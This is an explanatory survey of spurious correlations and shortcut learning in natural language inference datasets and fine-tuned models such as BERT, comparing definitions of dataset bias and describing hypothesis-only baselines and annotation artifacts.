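# Spurious correlations in language datasets and the fine-tuned models that learn them

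## Language inference, fine-tuning and shortcut learning

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the correct label that holds in one dataset but does not follow from the task, so it may fail on other data. Language datasets contain many. For example, in the standard datasets of sentence pairs used to teach models to recognise contradictions, the word *not* appears often in the contradictory pairs. As McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), a model might therefore answer "contradiction" whenever the input contains *not*.

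A shortcut, or heuristic, is a rule that relies on a spurious correlation and works on most training examples. When the correlation comes from the way people collected, wrote or labelled the data, researchers call it a dataset bias or an artifact. Shortcuts often use surface cues, which are properties of a text that can be recognized without understanding it, such as its length or the number of words that two sentences share. A model that has learned a shortcut does well on test examples from the same dataset but badly on examples where the correlation doesn't hold. Much of the evidence for this comes from natural language inference and from models of the same generation as BERT, which Google released in 2018.

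### Sentence pairs written to order

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their annotators an example of each label for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The premise entails "There are animals outdoors." It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch," since the dogs cannot run and sit at once. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, since the dogs could be puppies chasing a stick but need not be.

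Natural language inference (NLI) attracted researchers because it seemed to test language understanding on its own. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argue in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that the only hard machine-learning problem a system must solve to do well at NLI is representing what sentences mean. If they are right, a high score is good evidence of understanding, unless a system can reach it some other way.

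The Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), built by Bowman and colleagues, has 570,152 sentence pairs. The premises are existing photo captions. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. This kept the three labels balanced, but it also produced terse sentences, mostly around seven words long. A few workers reused the same sentence for many captions, although the project's help page told them not to.

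Williams and colleagues built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) by nearly the same procedure, with 387 annotators and premises from ten genres, including fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone conversations. MNLI has 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. The training data and the "matched" test set cover the same five genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

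The labels in SNLI and MNLI are fairly reliable. In both projects, four more people labelled each pair in a validation sample, and at least three of the five labels agreed in about 98% of cases. The weakness is that workers were given the label first and wrote a hypothesis to fit it, whereas the task defines the label as depending on the two sentences. Workers' writing habits could therefore leave traces of the label in the wording. For example, a quick way to write something definitely false is to negate the premise.

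### Pretraining and fine-tuning

BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) learns in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses 800 million words of unlabeled text from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia. The procedure selects 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), replaces most of them with a placeholder, and adjusts the network's weights to predict the originals from the context on both sides. It also trains the network to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source.

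Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task. For NLI, the network receives the premise and hypothesis as a single sequence with a special marker at the front. It turns the marker into a vector C, which summarises the pair, and one new layer with a weight matrix W converts C into a probability for each label, softmax(CWᵀ). In the smaller version of BERT, that layer adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights to a network of 110 million. Fine-tuning changes all the weights, old and new, but takes little computation. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the data, and none of their results took more than an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

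The larger version of BERT reached 86.7% accuracy on the matched MNLI test set, 4.6 points above the previous best. Always choosing the most common label scores about 36%. Such a model learns most of its English in pretraining, but it can learn what counts as entailment only from the labelled pairs. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates the general problem with bird classification. The model receives images and labels, and nothing in them specifies what makes a bird a waterbird, so a rule based on the background is as admissible as one based on the bird.

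### Why training settles on a shortcut

Fine-tuning normally uses standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n training examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, an optimiser searches for weights θ that make the average loss small:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's output on example i, and ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label. In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) observe that this optimisation takes no account of the spurious feature. A correct answer lowers the loss by the same amount whether or not the model used that feature to reach it.

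The rule "if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, answer entailment" correctly labels a pair from McCoy and colleagues, in which "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". The rule gives the same answer when the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", but that answer is wrong. Such counterexamples are rare in the training data. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) counts 727 in MNLI, less than 0.2% of the training set. A model could get all of them wrong and lose hardly any accuracy, which is why McCoy and colleagues write that the loss gives "little incentive" to learn anything harder.

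Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, and a large network can usually bring its loss close to zero even on a few hundred training examples that contradict a shortcut. Fitting those examples does not guarantee that a model has learned the proper rule. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with a small constructed dataset in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each of the 1,000 training examples was a list of 300 numbers. One number was the label itself, +1 or −1, so it predicted the label perfectly. Another was ten times as large but had the same sign as the label in only 90% of examples. The other 298 were random noise. A linear classifier with standard training got every training example right, but it scored below 40%, worse than chance, on test data where the large number had the wrong sign 90% of the time.

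The size of the weights explains this result. When some linear rule separates the training data perfectly, gradient descent tends towards the separating rule with the smallest weights that still clears a fixed margin on every example. The unreliable number is ten times as large as the reliable one, so a tenth of the weight gives the same margin. The shortcut fails on about 100 exceptions, but with 298 columns of noise, each exception has a nearly unique pattern, and small weights on the noise are enough to move it to the correct side. The classifier therefore used the shortcut where it worked and memorised the exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the shortcut is large enough and the exceptions few enough. Their result goes further than the argument from incentives, because a perfect feature was available here and the loss could have reached zero with it alone.

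In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties that this example combines: predictivity, or how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability, or how easily a network can extract it. In their synthetic data, networks with a nonlinear hidden layer relied on a less predictive feature over a more predictive one once the experimenters had amplified the less predictive one enough, and deeper networks did so more. Purely linear models showed little of this bias. This seems to conflict with the result from Puli and colleagues, probably because the data in Hermann and colleagues' experiment had no columns of noise that a linear model could use to memorise exceptions. It is reasonable to guess that word overlap is more available to a network than the question of who paid whom, but neither experiment tested this, since neither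 used sentences.

Pretraining somewhat reduces models' reliance on shortcuts, evidently by helping them generalize from a few hundred counterexamples. *An Empirical Study* removed the counterexamples to the overlap rule from MNLI before fine-tuning, and accuracy fell on test pairs designed to defeat that rule. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause a similar drop. With enough counterexamples removed, most pretrained models did no better on the test pairs than guessing.

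### What "overfitting" means here

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary movements of his questioners and failed when he could not see them. Researchers now use the horse's name for models that reach correct answers through unintended cues. The comparison is apt because Hans's ordinary public performances could not have revealed that he was relying on such cues.

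Such models are often said to "overfit" the dataset. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019), for instance, reports models "overfitting to the quirks of particular datasets". In textbooks, overfitting has a different meaning, which is high accuracy on the training examples and much lower accuracy on held-out examples from the same source. The SNLI paper includes an example of this kind, a classifier using individual words and word pairs that scored 99.7% on its training data and 78.2% on the test data. BERT's 86.7% on MNLI is accuracy on pairs that were not in its training data. If shortcuts contribute to that figure, they do so because the regularities behind them extend to the held-out data, though they are peculiar to the source.

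In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a rule that works on in-distribution test data, which comes from the same source as the training data, but fails on out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source. A rule that overfits in the textbook sense already fails in-distribution. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from moons. During training, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network can succeed by using shape, location or the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller, and no test with the same layout can reveal which rule it uses. The simple network that Geirhos and colleagues trained used location, and it dropped to guessing when they moved the shapes.

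*When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, notes that the usual practice of splitting one dataset at random into training and test portions cannot detect a shortcut, because the shortcut is equally present in both. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020) criticizes this style of evaluation for favoring models good at "capturing arbitrary statistical patterns in a fine-tuning data set".

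Testing across datasets is the obvious remedy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on one NLI dataset and tested them on another, including SICK, a smaller and partly machine-made collection. Accuracy fell by 24.9 points on average. BERT held up best of the six, with these results (accuracy in %):

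| BERT trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on MNLI | Tested on SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 |
| MNLI | 80.4 | 84.0 | 55.0 |

The columns are more informative than the rows, because within a column the test pairs stay the same and only the training source changes. On SNLI's test pairs, a model trained on MNLI scores ten points lower than one trained on SNLI, although the annotators of both datasets had very similar instructions. Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, because photo captions have their own vocabulary and subjects, and a model may legitimately benefit from having seen more of them. The SICK results are even harder to interpret because SICK seems to use a narrower notion of contradiction, which changes the task.

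MNLI's mismatched test set also tests out-of-distribution performance, but only by changing the genre of the premises. BERT scored 85.9% on it, less than one point below its 86.7% on the matched set. The hypotheses come from the same pool of annotators following much the same instructions, so any cue that arises from how they write hypotheses would survive the change of genre. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that NLI data written by crowdworkers in this way generally contains too few counterexamples to the overlap rule.

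A drop in accuracy on a new dataset shows that a model has learned something specific to the old one, but doesn't identify what. McCoy and colleagues tested for particular shortcuts by writing sentence pairs on which word overlap and two related rules give known wrong answers. The four NLI models they tested, including BERT, mostly gave those wrong answers. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem in pictures, using a benchmark of about 152,000 generated images of four dog breeds. Each breed tends to appear against certain backgrounds during training and against others in the test. Because the benchmark contains no text, it supports a claim about language only by analogy. The analogy rests on the shared training objective, average loss, and does not extend to the cues, which the experimenters planted, or to the size of the effects.

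The language models of 2026 are far larger than BERT and its contemporaries, and people often prompt them without any fine-tuning for the task. Later sections cover what researchers have found since BERT, but shortcut learning is still a concern. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from NLI test pairs. Large language models answering directly still kept 36–70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, compared with 14–29% on a dataset whose annotators had written hypotheses to fool strong models. Fine-tuned models also still learn more than the intended task. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, trained a model on financial advice from a right-leaning selection of Reddit posts, and its answers on unrelated political topics moved to the right.

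## When a predictive feature counts as dataset bias

A model fine-tuned on restaurant reviews may learn to use the words "pizza" and "delicious" because both predict a positive label. Most people would call its use of "pizza" a flaw and its use of "delicious" a sign of progress. The usual explanation is that only the correlation with "delicious" follows from the task, but researchers disagree about how to tell which correlations do.

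Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, because it arose by chance or because a third variable affects both of the others. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the term so strictly. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. In 126 papers, the objection was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data; in 104, that the feature is irrelevant to the task; in 80, that using it could do harm; and in 53, that a human would not use it. Some papers gave several reasons. A correlation can be spurious under one of these definitions but not another. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon, so neither causes the other, but their correlation is stable enough to help predict tides.

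Four cases from language tasks illustrate the disagreement: an actor's name in a film review, the word "amazing" in a film review, negation in NLI, and word overlap between a premise and its hypothesis.

### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the broadest position in *Competency Problems*, that all four are spurious whenever they predict the label. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label, and only combinations of features do. If xᵢ is the presence of one feature, such as a particular word, and y is the label, then p(y | xᵢ) must be uniform for every i. Given any single word, each label therefore has probability 1/2 in a two-label task and 1/3 in NLI, which has three labels.

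Gardner and colleagues argue that understanding language is a problem of this kind, because context can change what any word contributes. They accept that a film review containing "amazing" is more likely to be positive, but attribute this to how people happen to write film reviews. A competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it also occurs in negated and sarcastic sentences. Someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately should use the correlation, but someone who wants to test whether a machine understands how people express sentiment has to control for it.

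Anyone can check this condition by counting, and Gardner and colleagues build a statistical test on it. Choosing what to count still takes some judgement. They count words, but admit that the choice of what qualifies as a simple feature is "somewhat arbitrary".

### Eisenstein's pizza and sushi

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that counting treats "pizza" and "amazing" alike despite obvious differences. Some reviewers might well dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any for whom "amazing" is a negative word. Also, replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" preserves the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not.

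He makes the point precise with a toy grammar that generates short reviews. Each review names a food, then has a linking verb such as "was" or "wasn't", then an adjective phrase. Only the verb and the adjective affect the sentiment. The grammar begins by choosing a food and a sentiment together, with a number α between −1 and 1 that sets how strongly the two go together:

| Food and sentiment | Probability | When α = 0.6 |
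|---|---|---|
| Pizza, positive | (1 + α)/4 | 0.4 |
| Sushi, negative | (1 + α)/4 | 0.4 |
| Pizza, negative | (1 − α)/4 | 0.1 |
| Sushi, positive | (1 − α)/4 | 0.1 |

If the word "pizza" appears exactly when the grammar has chosen pizza, the probability that a review mentioning it is positive is

P(positive | pizza) = [(1 + α)/4] / [(1 + α)/4 + (1 − α)/4] = (1 + α)/2

With α = 0.6, this is 0.8 for pizza and 0.2 for sushi. A classifier that used only the food would be right 80% of the time. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any of these reviews never changes the sentiment, because the food plays no part in producing it. If the same classifier were tested on reviews by people who preferred sushi to the same degree, α would be −0.6 and its accuracy would be 20%.

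Negation shows the reverse. Once the grammar has chosen a sentiment, it has two ways to express it. For a positive review, it pairs a plain verb with a positive adjective with probability β₊, and otherwise a negated verb with a negative adjective. For a negative review, it pairs a plain verb with a negative adjective with probability β₋, and otherwise a negated verb with a positive adjective. Suppose that both probabilities are 1/2 and that there is only one word of each kind. Four endings are then equally common:

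| Ending | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| was delicious | Positive |
| wasn't disappointing | Positive |
| was disappointing | Negative |
| wasn't delicious | Negative |

Every word, including "wasn't", appears in one positive ending and one negative ending. If α is also zero, the data satisfy the competency condition exactly. Yet swapping "was" for "wasn't" always reverses the sentiment. A feature that is uninformative by itself can therefore still affect the label.

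People negate fewer than half of their sentences. If they negate 10% of the time whatever their opinion, then β₊ = β₋ = 0.9. Negation remains uninformative, but a review containing "delicious" is now positive with probability 0.9. Under the competency criterion, "delicious" is now an artifact merely because "was" is more common than "wasn't". Eisenstein says that such settings "do not meet any reasonable definition of bias". All three parts of the sentence are uninformative only if α = 0, β₊ = β₋ and β₊ = 1 − β₋. A larger grammar would add more conditions, so he expects real data almost never to meet them.

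This is a strong argument against equating a skewed word count with bias. It is a weaker argument against the advice about testing, because Gardner and colleagues never assumed that ordinary text would be balanced. A builder of test sets can still deliberately include many negated sentences, and passing such a test is stronger evidence of a model's ability than passing one made of ordinary reviews.

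### Counterfactual invariance

The causal alternative is to ask what would happen if the feature were different and everything else stayed the same. Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from an informal idea, that a model has a spurious correlation when it depends on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". To formalise it, let Z be that something, such as the name of the actor in a film review, and let X(z) be the review as it would have read with Z set to z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

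f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

for essentially every review. In other words, changing the actor's name never changes the prediction. Eisenstein applies the same idea to the correct label. Sentiment in his grammar is counterfactually invariant to the food, but not to the verb or the adjective. A model ought to be invariant to whatever the label is invariant to.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, had used a similar test on individual words. They call a word's correlation with a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in assigning that label. A simple classifier trained on film reviews gave "spielberg" a strong positive weight and "seagal", the surname of an actor known for martial-arts films, a larger negative weight than "failure". Two annotators who sorted such words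 into spurious and genuine agreed about 96% of the time and disagreed mostly over slang and abbreviations. People seem to agree on which words should matter, at least for single words in sentiment and toxicity tasks.

A dataset usually doesn't contain the counterfactual text, so someone has to write or imagine it. Wang and Culotta looked for naturally occurring substitutes. They matched "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" with "it works under the direction of kevin". Both fragments came from positive sentences, which suggested that the name made no difference. But the fragments also differ in other words, so comparing them only approximates changing the name alone.

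Eisenstein assumes that the text causes the label, which fits an annotator who reads a review and then rates it. This assumption fits SNLI less well, because its workers wrote each hypothesis to match a given label, so the label was also a cause of the text.

### Necessary but not sufficient

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), Joshi, Pan and He argue that researchers have been calling two different kinds of feature "spurious". The sentence "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is positive whichever director it names, so a model should ignore the name. Negation plays a different role in an NLI pair with the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". The label is contradiction, but nobody can tell what it should be if "not" is hidden, so a model that ignored negation here would have to guess.

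Joshi and colleagues express the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation. For a feature xᵢ and a label y:

- Probability of necessity (PN) = P(replacing xᵢ would change the label | the example contains xᵢ and has label y)
- Probability of sufficiency (PS) = P(putting xᵢ in would make the label y | the example lacks xᵢ and has another label)

A feature's probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) depend on the rest of the text, so both are averages over contexts. A feature with low PN and low PS, such as the director's name, is irrelevant, while one with high PN and low PS, such as negation, is necessary but not sufficient. The averages hide exceptions such as the film title *Titanic*, which is normally irrelevant to sentiment but matters in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

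To estimate PN, Joshi and colleagues used RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, to replace the feature in a random sample of 20 examples, then relabelled the results by hand. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap, and 0 for a double exclamation mark, which is irrelevant to NLI. With so few examples, the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 means little, but both are convincingly above zero.

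The figure of 0.7 for word overlap needs careful interpretation, because changing a shared word can also change what the sentence means. Take the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", which entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Joshi and colleagues change one shared word at a time, using replacements that RoBERTa proposes. "The teacher paid the doctor", "The actor liked the doctor" and "The actor paid the guard" all have new meanings and are neutral. Only "An actor paid the doctor" is still entailed. Rewriting the hypothesis as "The physician received money from the performer" would remove most of the overlap and keep the label, so 0.7 partly reflects how rarely RoBERTa proposes a synonym. Overlap is a relation between two sentences, and it may be impossible to change it without changing something else.

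Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, where PS is its probability of sufficiency, so a feature is completely non-spurious only if it determines the answer in every context. They concede that this may be too strict, since context can modify almost anything in language. The definition can also be too lenient. Among Eisenstein's four endings, the only positive one without negation is "was delicious", and adding negation makes it negative. The PS of negation for the negative label is therefore 1 and its spuriousness is 0, even though "wasn't disappointing" contains negation and is positive. That example doesn't affect the result because PS is calculated only from examples that initially lack the feature. The formula works better for NLI, where adding "not" to a neutral hypothesis often leaves it neutral.

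Even if the formula is flawed, the distinction behind it explains why negation is a difficult case. In the NLI datasets, "not" is associated with contradiction partly because of what the word means and partly because crowdworkers habitually negated the premise. Only the second cause is a dataset bias. Removing the bias should mean removing only the excess association that this habit produces, since a model that lost all sensitivity to negation would be worse at the task. Joshi and colleagues also found that balancing the data and erasing features from a model's representations affect the two kinds of feature differently.

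### The cost of balancing everything

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, follow the competency condition to its logical end. If single words are suspect because context can change their meaning, then pairs of words should be suspect for the same reason. Their example is a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
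| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Even if every word in a dataset appears equally often with positive and negative labels, a model could still memorise word pairs. If it learned that "very good" is positive, it would misjudge "not very good".

Balancing pairs of words too would leave nothing to learn in Eisenstein's grammar, because "was delicious" would have to be negative as often as positive. In general, if a dataset is balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text, the texts carry no information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any intermediate degree of balance removes all the spurious correlations while keeping enough signal, and whether an algorithm could find it.

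Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that such balance would be undesirable even if it were possible. Speakers leave most of the context unsaid, and listeners fill it in with defaults, such as that people are happy to receive gifts or that an elephant is taller than a zebra. These defaults have exceptions, so they are correlations that sometimes mislead, but a model without them would understand less. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between professions and gender, which they think designers have good reason to discourage.

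Defaults can also make a model overconfident. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa model fine-tuned for sentiment the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The writer could be pleased or disappointed, but the model predicted "positive" with 99.99% confidence. Three methods for identifying the words behind the prediction each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential. One hand-picked sentence can't show how common this is, but it does support their suggestion that models should sometimes be able to abstain, since relying on a weak cue doesn't hurt a model that must always choose a label.

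The mathematical argument is sound, but it only rules out complete balance. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves accept that partial balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. The argument about defaults is best read as being about training data. A model trained on ordinary text and tested on balanced text could keep its knowledge of gifts and elephants, and the test would still show whether it can set a default aside when the sentence requires it.

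### Universal, core, causal and invariant features

The opposite of a dataset bias is a feature whose relation to the label follows from the task and so holds across datasets. We can call this a "universal feature", but the term is not standard and can be confusing, because researchers who study the insides of neural networks use "universality" for something else. For example, in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) test whether different language models represent concepts in similar ways. A representation could be universal in that sense and still encode a shortcut that every model learns.

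Papers on spurious correlations more often use the terms core, causal or invariant feature. A core feature is part of what the label means. In artificial data, there is no doubt about which features are core. For example, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, generate one set of numbers from the label and another from an attribute that only tends to agree with the label. For natural data, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) ties core features to "the semantic structure of the problem", and *DDB* (2025) says they "causally determine" the label. Neither description is specific enough for an annotator to use in deciding a difficult case.

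*Salient ImageNet* (2021) ran into this problem when it asked crowdworkers to sort visual features. It first defined a feature as spurious if removing it would not change the label. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for dogs, since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. By the same test, "amazing" would seem spurious in a long, enthusiastic film review, because deleting it would leave plenty of other praise. Redundant evidence looks irrelevant when one removes it piece by piece, and PN has the same weakness. *Salient ImageNet* switched to defining core features as those that are always part of the object.

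An invariant feature is one whose relation to the label stays the same across environments, meaning datasets collected in different places or ways. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for a representation of the input for which one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Their introductory example has a variable X₁ that causes Y, which in turn causes X₂:

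Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both. The best linear prediction from both variables gives X₂ a weight of 10/11 in the first environment and 20/21 in the second, and X₁ the small remainder. Pooling the data, as standard training does, would therefore produce a predictor that relies mainly on X₂. If something later interfered with X₂, the predictor would fail badly. X₂ is a consequence of Y, and no third variable creates the link between them. This is why *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that correcting for such variables will not catch every shortcut.

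Causation and invariance often go together, and Eisenstein gives a reason to expect this in language. The frequency of words and constructions varies a good deal between kinds of text, while word meanings are fairly stable. Still, a causal feature needn't be invariant by itself. If reviewers in a new dataset negated 30% of their sentences instead of 10%, the probability that a review containing "delicious" is positive would fall from 0.9 to 0.7, though the word's meaning would not change. In the grammar, only the combination of verb and adjective has a fixed relation to sentiment. Gardner and colleagues are at least right that what is universal in language is mostly how words combine.

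Invariance is attractive in practice because researchers can test for it whenever they have several datasets, but the result depends on which datasets they have. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple setting in which the method of Arjovsky and colleagues favours an invariant predictor that generalises worse to new environments. A more ordinary risk is that a habit shared by the workers who wrote SNLI and MNLI could look invariant across the two datasets. As Bell and Wang observe, no correlation holds under every conceivable distribution, so requiring a correlation to generalise means little until someone states which distributions matter.

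Not every unstable correlation comes from the way people built a dataset. Waterbirds spend more time near water than other birds do, so even an unbiased sample of the world's bird photographs would contain a correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds. The correlation is spurious for recognising birds, and a classifier that relies on the background will fail on a duck in a car park, but collecting more such photographs would not remove it. A dataset bias in the narrow sense, such as the word "cat" predicting contradiction in SNLI, should disappear if different people wrote the sentences under different instructions.

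### What the definitions have in common

The results for the four cases differ by criterion. The entry for "amazing" under necessity and sufficiency extends an example from Joshi and colleagues, in which adding "the movie is brilliant" to a review is likely to make it positive.

| Feature | Competency condition | Counterfactual invariance of the label | Necessity and sufficiency | Stability across datasets |
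|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's name in a film review | Spurious if it predicts the label | Invariant, so spurious | Irrelevant | Low, since it depends on the actor's films |
| "Amazing" in a film review | Spurious | Not invariant | Often necessary in a short review; often sufficient, but not always | Fairly high, but varies with negation and sarcasm |
| Negation in NLI | Spurious if it predicts the label | Not invariant | Necessary, not sufficient | Varies with how people write hypotheses |
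| Word overlap in NLI | Spurious if it predicts the label | Depends on whether the change in overlap also changes the meaning | Necessary by the estimate of 0.7, not sufficient | Low, since a writer can easily construct exceptions |

Under all of the definitions, a model should not rely on the actor's name, and none of the four features settles the label by itself. A model that answers from any one of them alone will therefore fail on sentences that a competent reader understands. The definitions differ on what a good model should do instead. It should ignore the name, but ignoring the other three features would often discard part of the evidence, so the model has to learn how that evidence interacts with the rest of the text.

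Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge, and his grammar shows why. If α is 0.6 and β₊ and β₋ are both 0.8, a review that mentions pizza is positive with probability 0.8, and so is a review that contains "delicious". No statistical test on either word alone could reveal that "delicious" affects the sentiment and "pizza" does not. Telling them apart requires knowing that a review's sentiment depends on what it says about the food, not on which food it is. A second dataset might help, but only if its reviewers' tastes differ from those in the first, and choosing such a dataset requires the same knowledge.

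He doesn't think anyone will write down a complete causal model of language, and he doesn't think researchers need one. A partial model, such as the assumption that a film review's sentiment doesn't depend on who the actors are, is enough to justify swapping names in a test and checking whether the predictions change. This kind of assumption is easy to defend for names but harder to state for word overlap, where a researcher has to decide which rewordings preserve the meaning before knowing which predictions should stay the same.

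## What word statistics and partial inputs reveal about datasets

Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise depends on both sentences, so a classifier trained on only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing. If such a partial-input baseline beats chance, its extra accuracy must come from regularities in the part of the input it receives. Researchers can run this test without judging which features are legitimate, but they need that judgement to interpret the result.

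### Hypotheses without premises

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI. At about the same time, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a small neural network. Their accuracies (in %) were similar, although Poliak and colleagues used MNLI's validation sets instead of its test sets:

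| Dataset | Always choosing the most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Accuracy on MNLI barely falls when the genre changes, as one would expect if the cues come from the annotators' writing habits.

Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and on six the hypothesis-only classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, whose creators asked people to write the hypotheses. SICK's creators produced many sentences by rule and asked people only to judge the pairs. On that dataset, the classifier gave every hypothesis the most common label.

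One of the six datasets is harder to call biased. Its hypotheses state properties of participants in an event, such as whether they were sentient. The classifier scored 86.6% without the premises, when the best published result with them was 80.6%. It correctly accepted that experts were sentient and rejected the claim that a campaign was. Poliak and colleagues distinguished such world knowledge from annotators' habits. A high partial-input score means that many examples can be answered without the rest of the input, but finding out why takes further analysis.

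### How annotators create the cues

In SNLI and MNLI the why is fairly clear. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers settled on quick ways to produce a sentence for each label. SNLI contains these three hypotheses for the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock":

| Label | Hypothesis | Likely method |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "There are at least three people on a loading dock." | Leave out gender and make the number approximate |
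| Neutral | "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." | Add a plausible purpose |
| Contradiction | "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." | Negate something |

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find the ones that these habits favour. PMI is the logarithm of how many times more often a word and a label occur together than they would if independent. The top words for contradiction in SNLI include "nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat". A sleeping person cannot be doing whatever the caption describes, and "cat" is probably there because many photos show dogs. Entailed hypotheses replace "dog" with "animal" and "guitar" with "instrument". Neutral ones add adjectives such as "tall" and "sad", or a clause with "because".

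The instructions probably encouraged some of this. The project's example for the two dogs running through a field used "animals" and "outdoors" in the entailed sentence and "to catch a stick" in the neutral one, and both patterns recur throughout the dataset.

Hypothesis length also hints at the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. One reason is that workers could produce an entailed sentence by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs.

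No single word accounts for the classifiers' accuracy. Poliak and colleagues counted "Nobody" in 52 hypotheses, all of them contradictions, but these are a tiny fraction of the dataset. Even the words with the highest PMI for a label each occur in at most about 8% of that label's hypotheses. The classifiers must combine many cues, most of them weak or rare.

Replacing crowdworkers with a language model does not solve the problem. The 2025 study *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* had several models write NLI hypotheses, then tested a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses, without the premises. The classifier scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, so some of the same patterns seem to appear more consistently in GPT-4's hypotheses than in those written by people.

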